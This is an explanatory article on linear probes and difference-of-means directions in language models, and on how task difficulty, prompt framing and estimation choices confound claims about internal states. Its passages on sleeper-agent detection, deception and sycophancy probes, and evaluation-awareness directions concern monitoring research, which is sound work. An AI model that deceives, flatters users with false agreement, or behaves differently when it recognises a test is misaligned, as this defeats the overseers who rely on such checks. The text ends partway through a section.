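# Separating internal states from task difficulty with linear probes and activation directions

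## Linear probes, directions and the problem of task difficulty

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts some property from the numbers a neural network computes internally. Researchers fit probes to large language models to learn what information a model carries partway through its processing, such as a word's part of speech or whether the answer it is writing will be correct. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 also uses probes to argue that a model is in some state that its output does not show, such as being confident, working hard, recognising that it is being tested, or holding a verdict it does not give. This argument works only if the probe detects the state itself. In datasets of problems to solve, many things vary with difficulty, so a probe that detects hard problems can look much like one that detects doubt.

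### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has a vector, or list of numbers, called the hidden activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer takes the current vectors, mixes in information from other positions through a mechanism called attention, transforms the result at each position, and adds its output to the existing vector. The activation at layer 20 is therefore the token's initial encoding plus everything the first 20 layers have added. Qwen3-14B, the model studied in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), has 40 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers each. To read an activation, a researcher has to choose a layer and a position.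 The last token of the question is a common choice because the model has by then processed the whole problem but written none of its answer.

A direction is a vector with the same number of entries as the activation. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products gives their dot product, a single number that serves as the activation's score along that direction. Dividing the score by the direction's length gives a projection in the strict sense, but doesn't change how the scores rank. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that one direction can stand for one concept. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because linear probes succeed for many properties but researchers have also found representations that are clearly not linear.

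Suppose activations had only two numbers, and a model made six attempts at mathematics problems.

| Attempt | Problem | Outcome | Activation | Score along (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | easy | right | (7, 1) | 13 |
| B | easy | right | (6, 2) | 10 |
| C | hard | right | (5, 3) | 7 |
| D | easy | wrong | (6, 1) | 11 |
| E | hard | wrong | (6, 4) | 8 |
| F | hard | wrong | (0, 4) | −4 |

The right attempts average (6, 2) and the wrong ones average (4, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, −1), the difference-of-means direction for correctness. Attempt A then scores 2 × 7 − 1 × 1 = 13, and the same calculation gives the other scores in the column.

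A linear probe does the same arithmetic, but with a direction learned through training. It computes w · h + b, where h is the activation, w is the direction and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no label, it converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the labelled examples as closely as possible. The two methods can produce different directions.

Most studies report how well a score separates two classes as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the table, the right attempt scores higher in six of the nine possible pairings of a right attempt with a wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.67.

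The figure of 0.67 is too high because it comes from the same six attempts that produced the direction. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, and there are often only hundreds of examples, so a probe can fit its training data perfectly by chance. It should therefore be judged on held-out examples, which played no part in training. Splitting the data at random is not always enough. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that leakage inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model, because several rows came from each source item and a random split put some in the training set and others in the test set. When a model makes many attempts at one problem, all of them should go in the same set.

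### Confidence or difficulty

In a larger version of the toy example, a model attempts several thousand mathematics problems. A researcher records activations before the answer appears, trains a probe to separate the attempts that will succeed from those that will fail, and gets a high AUROC on held-out problems. One plausible interpretation is that the probe has found an internal sense of how sure the model is.

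In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read activations from three families of models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, after the question and before the model generated any tokens. A direction trained on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly also worked on other knowledge datasets, and its score correlated strongly with whether a model replied "I don't know". They took the correlation as a sign that the direction captures confidence as well as correctness.

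*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence, a model's degree of certainty about its own answer, from difficulty, a property of the problem that is reflected in how well a population of solvers does. It measures difficulty as the share of a reference group of language models, excluding the model under study, that gets the problem wrong. A model can be confident on a problem that most of the others get wrong, but confidence and difficulty are usually correlated. On two sets of mathematics problems, harder problems tended to have longer solutions (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.57) and answers that changed more when the same problem was presented in a different form (0.56 and 0.53). Both correlations remained when the analysis included only problems that the model had answered correctly.

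In the running example, a hard problem brings more errors, longer working and different wording, and any of these may leave a trace in the activations. Difficulty is a confound, meaning a property that varies with the state in the data, so a probe can score well by detecting difficulty instead of the state. Kirin compares such a probe to a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard, and who will often be right without watching the student. Probes can detect difficulty, since *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) and *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) both fitted linear probes to it directly.

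The six attempts in the table illustrate the problem. All three easy attempts score higher than all three hard ones, so the direction separates easy from hard with an AUROC of 1, even though nobody fitted it to detect difficulty. When a right and a wrong attempt of the same difficulty are compared, the right one scores higher in two of the four pairs, which is chance level.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tests how well difficulty alone predicts success. It uses 192,315 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 91,573 problems, and predicts the success of each attempt from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, without reading the attempt itself. This predictor reached an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt, so a finer measure of difficulty would presumably do better. Published AUROCs for probes on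 the internal states of reasoning models range from 0.79 to 0.95. The result does not prove that any particular probe reads difficulty, but it does mean that an AUROC in that range, from data that pool many problems, is not enough to distinguish difficulty from confidence.

Other confounds work the same way. Sahoo and colleagues took 750 questions from three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation). A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and another identified the source benchmark with 100% accuracy. They then subtracted the part of the activations that could be predicted linearly from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

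They conclude that the probe detects format, but the data support a weaker claim. Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the benchmark also removed the reasoning type. Statisticians call this aliasing. The two candidate labels agree on all the fitting data, so we can't tell from the fit which one the probe detects. The 100% accuracy and the fall to chance are therefore not evidence for or against distinct modes of reasoning.

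### Control tasks and what they miss

Doubts about what a probe reads are almost as old as the method. According to Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, the first probing studies date from 2015 and predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. A year later, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, put probes on the intermediate layers of image classifiers and likened them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer they probed. The same paper also gave an early reason for caution, because probes did well even on an untrained network. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with random weights, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers.

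Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the probe to predict that label. Knowledge of grammar cannot help, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging with representations from ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer had almost the same accuracy on the real task, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5. Results like these are a good reason to prefer linear probes, and Barez and colleagues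 still advise using the least expressive probe that is sufficient for the task.

Selectivity does little to rule out difficulty, though. Random labels expose a probe that memorises, but a probe that detects difficulty can easily pass the control task, because it uses information that is in the activations and predicts success on new problems. A useful control has to target the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict which hidden states from a written-out chain of reasoning recover the answer when researchers patch them into another run of the model. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe might only be detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their shuffled counterparts,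 by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another. Shuffling labels among attempts at the same problem would control for difficulty in the same way.

Difference-of-means directions need another control, because they are not trained on the data they score and have little chance to memorise it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined directions meant to show whether a model recognises an evaluation. A direction constructed to carry no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of each published score, because the test items differed in their surface form.

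### Four claims and the evidence each needs

Papers draw four conclusions from probes, sometimes in the same sentence, and each needs different evidence. The conclusions are that some information can be decoded from the activations, that it is distinct from task difficulty, that the model uses it, and that the model holds it without expressing it.

Showing that a property can be decoded requires the least evidence. A held-out AUROC clearly above chance and good selectivity are enough, and some uses require nothing more. Barez and colleagues cite a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. The detector used a difference-of-means direction from a small set of prompts and identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. It can serve as an alarm without explaining the mechanism behind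 that behaviour. Similarly, a system that sends hard problems to a larger model can rely on a probe for difficulty. A failure to decode is harder to interpret, since the property may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

To count as a measure of confidence, a predictor of errors must track something other than task difficulty. One way to test this is to measure the angle between directions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could predict both a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, but along orthogonal directions. Another is to compare the probe with a baseline predictor that sees only the question, not the model's attempt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats such a baseline.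 The same paper also changed its data to separate correctness from date. If a dataset contains only easy questions about the period before the model's training cutoff and other questions about the period after it, "correct" and "before the cutoff" are nearly the same label, so the paper added obscure questions from before the cutoff that the model still gets wrong.

The clearest comparison is between a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem. Kirin's results show why one kind of evidence is rarely enough. On a set of logic questions, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's own token probabilities. On 1,164 further questions, those probabilities plus a few facts about the question predicted success as well as the hidden states did (0.681 against 0.683), which suggests that the probe was picking up difficulty.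 But when a right and a wrong answer to the same question were compared, the probe still scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. Difficulty cannot explain this result, because both answers in a pair are to the same question.

Belinkov's review points out that researchers train a probe separately from the model, so its success shows that activations correlate with a property but not that the model uses the property in its predictions. Testing for a causal role requires an intervention. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and erasure removes the directions that predict the property. Belinkov describes an experiment by Elazar and colleagues in which erasing a property that a probe read well sometimes caused little loss in the model's performance.

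An intervention is not decisive by itself, whether or not it changes behaviour. Behaviour may stay the same because the model carries the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out, or change because the intervention disturbed several things at once. Random directions of equal size are a useful baseline. When Sahoo and colleagues steered between their supposed modes of reasoning, the effect was not significantly larger than that of 20 random directions (p = 0.286). Even if a model does use a direction, that doesn't show that the direction represents something distinct from difficulty. Steering along a pure difficulty direction could well change how long a model works or how often it gives up, even though the direction has nothing to do with confidence.

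A claim that a model holds something without expressing it requires comparing its internal state with its whole output, not just the final word. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. They had made half the conclusions invalid with a single change of meaning in each. The model answered YES every time, but a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

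Villuri and colleagues argue that such a probe should be compared with everything available without internal access, including the text of the answer, the difficulty of the task and the model's logit margin, which is its output score for YES minus its score for NO. The margin alone ranked valid conclusions above spoiled ones with an AUROC of 0.887, even though a uniform lean towards YES had made every margin positive and so every answer YES. If the probe is compared only with these printed answers, the hidden states seem to contain a verdict that is completely missing from the output, but the probe's advantage over the margin is about 0.08.

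## How a direction is estimated and how stable it is

To test whether a direction tracks confidence or only difficulty, researchers first have to compute it, which means choosing a set of contrasting examples, a token position, a layer and a formula. Some of these choices hardly affect the result, but others can produce a very different direction from the same model.

### Choosing the examples, the token and the layer

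Contrasting examples can come from prompts written to put the model in different states. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used this method for deception. They took 306 true statements and cut the last five words from each, so that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. They gave each shortened statement to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice as the start of its own reply, once after instructions describing an honest assistant and once after instructions describing a deceptive one. They read activations only from the statement, because the instructions contain the words "honest" and "deceptive", which would reveal the label.

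Researchers can also estimate a direction from outcome labels, such as whether the model solved a problem or, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, whether a patched hidden state recovered the answer. These labels don't depend on anyone's wording, but they correlate with problem difficulty. Contrasting prompts can hold the problem fixed, but the direction will also reflect their differences in wording.

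The token position limits what an activation can contain. At the last token of the question, two attempts at the same problem have identical activations, because the model has not yet written anything that could differ. No direction read at that position can distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one. Activations inside the answer can differ between attempts, but there are many tokens to combine.

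The best choice of tokens for a probe depends on where in the text the evidence is. Bajwa and Poesio compared probes that use only the last token, average over tokens, or learn a weight for each token. On real conversations labelled by how much was at stake, logistic regression averaged over tokens reached an AUROC of 0.774, while neither of the last-token probes exceeded 0.687. On sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim), a last-token probe did best, with 0.879 on arithmetic questions unlike its training data. Sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging diluted the difference.

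Most studies fit a direction at every layer and keep the one that scores best in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data. In Bajwa and Poesio's 32-layer model, this method selected layer 12 for deception, 20 for high stakes and 19 for sycophancy. But many layers can score almost equally well. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996. When Noël resampled the test items for published directions on evaluation awareness (whether a model recognises that it is being tested), the best layer varied over a median of 26% of the network's depth and a maximum of 83%. Showing that a state is represented at a particular depth therefore requires the full distribution of best layers across resamples.

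### Three formulas for a direction

Let μ₊ be the mean activation of the examples with the state and μ₋ the mean of those without it. The difference-of-means direction is

d = μ₊ − μ₋

The difference in means requires no training and has no settings to adjust. When the examples come in matched pairs, it equals the average difference within pairs, so anything that contributes equally to both members of a pair cancels out.

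Logistic regression turns the score w · h + b into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)). It then chooses w and b to minimise

−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (α/2)‖w‖²

where y is 1 for examples with the state and 0 for the others, and n is the number of examples. The sum measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels. The last term penalises large weights, which limits how far the probe can fit its training data by chance. The penalty α changes the direction as well as its length, so it needs a principled choice. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tries eight values from 0.0001 to 1,000 and keeps the one with the best AUROC on questions held out within the training data.

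Ridge regression suits labels that are numbers, such as the share of solvers who fail a problem. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty, Σ (y − w · h − b)² + λ‖w‖², and has an exact solution:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X is one activation minus the mean activation, y holds the labels minus their mean, and I is the identity matrix.

The formulas are closely related because, when the labels in the ridge formula are 0 and 1, Xᵀy is a multiple of μ₊ − μ₋. A very large λ makes the ridge direction nearly identical to the difference of means. With λ at zero and enough data, the formula multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which describes how the activations' components vary together. The result points the same way as linear discriminant analysis, which Braun (2025) writes as Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors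 in Language Models*, where Σ is the covariance within the classes. Two studies that use different penalties can therefore get different directions from the same activations.

Researchers often standardise activations before training a probe, by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ. To compare the probe's weights with a difference of means computed on raw activations, they have to divide each weight by the corresponding σ. Otherwise the two vectors are in different coordinates, and the angle between them doesn't measure how similar the directions are.

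### Weight vectors and activation patterns

A classifier's weight vector can point in a different direction from the difference between the class means. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b. The number b equals the length of the prompt, and a equals the length plus 1 if the model is in the state and just the length otherwise. Subtracting b from a recovers the state exactly, so an ideal classifier has the weights (1, −1). But if prompts with and without the state are equally long on average, the class means differ only in a, and the mean difference is (1, 0). The classifier gives b a negative weight to cancel the variation in prompt length that a and b share, even though b alone contains no information about the state.

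The usual measure of agreement between two directions is their cosine, the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In this example the cosine between the weights and the mean difference is 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees, although neither vector contains any estimation error.

Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014 for models that decode brain activity. Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, which gives the activation pattern:

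a = Cov(h) w

The pattern describes how activations change as the classifier's score changes. In the example, it points along (1, 0), with no weight on b. The general formula, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies to decoders of brain signals, also multiplies by the inverse of the scores' covariance. For a single direction, this inverse is a positive number, so it doesn't change where the pattern points.

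*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares the weight vector, the activation pattern and the mean difference for 150 logistic probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two language models. The activation pattern and the mean difference were almost the same, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weight vector and the activation pattern was only 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees.

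For least-squares regression without a penalty, the pattern is exactly proportional to the mean difference, so the figure of 0.99 mostly confirms that penalised logistic probes behave similarly. The low cosines are more informative because they show that "the direction" a paper reports for a state could be either of two vectors more than 70 degrees apart.

Either vector can pick up difficulty. Suppose b in the example is the difficulty of the problem instead of the length of the prompt, and problems on which the model is in the state are two units easier on average. The mean difference is now (−1, −2), which mostly tracks difficulty. Among equally difficult problems, it gives a lower score when the state is present. The weights (1, −1) still isolate the state, but only because b measures difficulty perfectly in this toy model. With real activations, a classifier keeps as much of the difficulty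 signal as helps it predict the label.

### Resampling the examples

A direction fitted to a sample has sampling error. The simplest check is to split the examples into two halves, keeping all attempts at the same problem in the same half, then fit a direction on each half and compute the cosine between the two directions.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains each of its 150 probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and reports the cosine between the two least similar versions. The median cosine was 0.82 and 0.84 for the two models' weight vectors, and 0.99 for both the pattern and the mean difference. Any two versions share about three quarters of their training questions, so these figures are higher than they would be for versions trained on disjoint halves of the questions. The gap between the estimators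 is still large, and it favours the mean difference for describing a direction rather than classifying new cases.

Braun tested how many examples a difference of means needs. He used 36 sets of questions about the behaviour of Llama 2-7B-Chat, such as whether it chooses a small reward now over a large one later. Each pair of examples was the same question with opposite answers filled in. He computed directions from random subsets and compared them with the direction from all 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

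Those subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which raises the cosine. If the differences between paired activations were pure noise, a subset of 100 would still have an expected cosine of about √(100/500), or 0.45, with the full set. Braun's figures are well above that, so most of the directions are real features of the data. Convergence was slower for behaviours whose activation differences varied more in direction from pair to pair, so a sample large enough for one state may be too small for another.

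A probe can predict accurately even if its direction is unstable. If two numbers in an activation are always equal, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical scores although they are perpendicular. Real activations contain many numbers that nearly duplicate each other, so small changes in the training data can shift weight between them with little effect on accuracy.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reports large shifts of this sort in a small puzzle-solving network with 27 million parameters, which refines a high-level and a low-level internal state over repeated steps. Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes with five random seeds and measured how well the directions for the same property agreed. For comparison, random directions in this 512-dimensional space had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.035.

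On maze puzzles, probes on the high-level state predicted whether a cell was a wall, was free or lay on the best path. They were at least 98.6% accurate, and their directions had cosines of 0.76 to 0.79 across seeds. Five other probes were 77.8% to 84.9% accurate, but their directions had cosines of only 0.02 to 0.19 across seeds. The probe for dead ends was 83.5% accurate, yet its directions from different seeds were no closer to each other than random vectors. On the low-level state, the dead-end probe was 89.5% accurate, but the cosine across seeds was only 0.22.

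In their Sudoku results, three probes detected whether a digit broke the rules for its row, column or box. Directions for the same rule had a cosine similarity of about 0.71 across seeds, while directions for different rules had a similarity of about 0.95. This is probably because probes fitted on the same sample share its quirks. A high cosine similarity between two directions from one dataset can therefore overstate how similar they would be if estimated from fresh data.

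### Changing the prompt

Splitting the examples leaves the wording of the prompts unchanged. Noël tested how much the wording matters for directions meant to capture evaluation awareness. Such a direction is usually the difference between the mean activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe normal deployment. Researchers then measure how well it separates other test-like and deployment-like texts, and compare the score across models. The method does not specify which announcement to use.

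Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as deployment. One evaluation framing describes a trial monitored by an oversight team, and one deployment framing describes a private everyday chat. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gives 36 pairs. All of them use the same task text, so only the framing can cause a difference between the resulting directions. The study covered ten models in four families, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

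Directions computed from the same pair of framings on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings. The evaluation framing accounted for 39.9% and the deployment framing for 31.5%.

The near-perfect agreement within a pair comes largely from the design. Because the task text is identical on both sides, subtraction removes most of its effect and leaves the effect of the framing, which is the same for every task. A single task was enough to recover the direction at a cosine of 0.9925. In another researcher's contrast set, where the wording varied from item to item, one item gave only 0.138, although the split-half cosine was still 0.931. A high split-half cosine therefore shows that there were enough examples,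 but not that another researcher's prompts would give a similar direction.

The effect was also present with the last token alone, so averaging over all the tokens, many of which come from the framing, does not appear to exaggerate it. With the last token, the cosine across pairs was 0.3520, slightly lower than with averaging, against 0.9835 within a pair.

Braun's thesis supports the same conclusion for other behaviours. He varied the training prompts in seven ways, by adding instructions, worked examples or a filled-in answer. Directions for the same behaviour had cosines of 0.07 to 0.86 with one another. Directions from prompts with an instruction and no filled-in answer converged fastest, mostly passing a cosine of 0.95 with only ten pairs. However, directions from different kinds of prompts without a filled-in answer still had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another. Some of the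 spread comes from the token position, because the model's computation differs just before and just after it writes an answer.

The choice of framing also changed how evaluation-awareness scores varied with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that the scores rise with size, while Manek reported in 2026 that they fall. Noël got both results from the same four Qwen2.5 models by changing the framing. In the table, the evaluation framing is always the monitored trial, and only the deployment framing changes. Each score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer.

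| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving requests from an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ran from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive values and 15 negative ones.

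To check whether these values were just noise, Noël recomputed the 36 trends on separate halves of the scoring texts. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for halving the data. Each framing therefore produces a repeatable trend in these four models, but four models are a weak basis for any claim about size, and the trends may not hold in larger models. Two other families, Qwen3 with six sizes and OLMo-2 with four, also had both positive and negative trends. Positive trends were more common there, at 67% of pairs in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2.

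Noël then divided the variance of the scores among its sources. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8%. A much larger part came from the interaction between model and framing, meaning that different framings ranked the models in different orders. The reliability of a ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₚ/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

where σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘₚ the interaction of model and prompt pair, σ²ₘᵢ the interaction of model and test items, and σ²ᵣ the remainder. The study uses k prompt pairs and n blocks of items. With one of each, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, because they leave the model-prompt term untouched. Unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541.

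The remedy is therefore to use many prompts and report the score for each. Noël estimates that a reliability of 0.80, a conventional standard, requires at least about nine pairs, but this assumes that the models really differ as much as published scores suggest. With the differences measured in the Qwen2.5 models, no number of pairs would be enough. The OLMo-2 models differed more, with 13.1% of the variance between models, so the formula gives ten pairs. These estimates come from only a few models, so nine or ten is better treated as a rough lower bound than as a target. The angles between directions are better supported because they come from all ten models.

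Smaller choices that papers often omit also mattered. Noël wrote 12 versions of one published procedure that all fit its description but differed in details such as which tokens to drop before averaging. When the analysis included these versions, the differences between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point, a change in how a file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

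Models may still represent being tested. The 27.3% of variance that the framings share might reflect such a representation or something else that evaluation prompts have in common. The same doubt applies to a confidence or effort direction estimated from a single pair of prompts.

### Stability figures to report

A study that compares a state direction with a difficulty direction should first report how stable each one is. To measure sampling error, it should compute the cosine between directions estimated from disjoint halves of the problems, averaged over many random splits. For trained probes, it should also report the lowest cosine between seeds, the regularisation penalty, and whether the weights are in raw or standardised coordinates. If the cosine between two seeds is low, the correlation between the two probes' scores on held-out examples shows whether they still rank those examples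 similarly. A probe with unstable weights can still be a good detector, but its angle to another direction has little meaning.

For directions built from prompts, the study should report the cosine between directions from independently written sets of prompts, preferably ten or more. For directions built from outcomes, the nearest equivalent is to compare the direction with one from a second dataset or from a different way of posing the same problems. Reporting agreement between neighbouring layers and between reasonable token positions takes little extra work.

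These cosines need a baseline. In a space of d dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.8/√d, which is 0.035 for 512 dimensions and 0.011 for the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen3-14B. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, so directions fitted to meaningless labels usually have a higher absolute cosine than that. Refitting with shuffled labels gives a more realistic baseline. Sampling error tends to push the cosine between two directions towards zero, which can make a state look independent of difficulty only because the estimates are noisy.

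## What probes for difficulty find

To rule out difficulty as the explanation for a probe's success, a researcher needs a difficulty score for each problem. The score can come from people, other models, the model under study or the length of that model's reasoning. Scores from different sources often rank the same problems differently, so a probe that is independent of one score may still depend on another.

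### Kinds of difficulty label

The simplest human label is a rating, such as the levels from 1 to 5 in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Competitions also publish the share of students who solved each problem, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used these shares to score about 4,000 problems from American school competitions. Later studies call this collection AMC, after the American Mathematics Competitions, one of its sources.

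The share of solvers depends on who sat the test. Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test takers together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that test taker j answers question i correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

where θⱼ is the taker's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the taker has a 50% chance. One extra unit of ability raises it to 73%. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain the recorded answers. If everyone answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions exactly as their error rates do, so it helps mainly when different takers saw different questions.

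The test takers can also be language models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fitted the Rasch model to the answers of more than 4,300 models on each of six benchmarks. Ding and colleagues did something similar for GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. An "IRT difficulty" can therefore describe how hard a question is for students or for models, and the two are easy to confuse.

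A third label is the success rate of the model under study. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* estimates it by sampling answers to each problem and counting the correct ones, with 50 samples for small models and five for a larger one. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the standard error is 0.07 with 50 samples and 0.22 with five. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, avoid sampling for each new question by using a function that predicts the expected quality of the output from the model's initial hidden state.

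Length of reasoning is the easiest difficulty label to obtain because it doesn't require correct answers. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid et al., 2026) uses the logarithm of the number of tokens that one reference model wrote for each of 497 olympiad problems, averaged over two attempts. Lee, Yin et al. (2025) object to such labels in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* because strong models often reach the answer early and then keep exploring alternatives, which inflates the count. Some weaker models also give up on the hardest problems and write less.

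### Where the labels disagree

Kordi and colleagues compared their model-based difficulty estimates with school grade, expert ratings, length of the reference answer and number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for reasoning steps in GSM8K. But the correlation was −0.08 for reasoning steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects.

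Direct comparisons in mathematics show moderate agreement between what humans and language models find difficult. *RIDE* (2025), a paper on rewriting mathematics problems to make them harder, reports a rank correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and the average accuracy of language models. It also warns against fitting item response theory (IRT) to a few related models, because difficulties estimated from 11 Qwen models correlated poorly with both accuracy and human ratings.

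The agreement is no better outside mathematics. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared the probability that models assigned to the correct answer with the share of people who answered correctly. The correlations were highest on one set of reading questions, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models.

Two rankings with a correlation of 0.5 share about a quarter of their variance. A study that controls only for human difficulty ratings could therefore fail to control for most of the variation in how difficult tasks are for the model.

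### Human difficulty and the model's own

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* tested whether linear probes can recover such labels from 60 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each dataset, the researchers sampled 500 problems and recorded activations at every layer for the tokens that follow the question. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and labelled difficulty on held-out problems and kept the best layer and position for each model.

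The best correlation was 0.88 on AMC and 0.81 on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, both with labels based on human performance. On GSM8K, where the labels came from language models, it was 0.58. Probes also improved more with model size on the human labels. According to the paper's fitted curves, a tenfold increase in parameters closes about 10% of the gap to a perfect correlation on AMC and 14% on Codeforces, but 5% on GSM8K.

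The paper concludes that models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for other language models. However, AMC and GSM8K differ in their problems as well as in the source of their labels. GSM8K contains only elementary arithmetic, so its problems probably span a narrower range of difficulty, which makes them harder to rank.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* removes this problem by labeling the same AMC questions with both human difficulty and the model's own success rate. It also trains a baseline on TF-IDF features, which weight the words in each problem by how distinctive they are. The table shows rank correlations on held-out problems. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI with three settings for how long it reasons.

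| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Human difficulty, words only | Own success rate, probe | Own success rate, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
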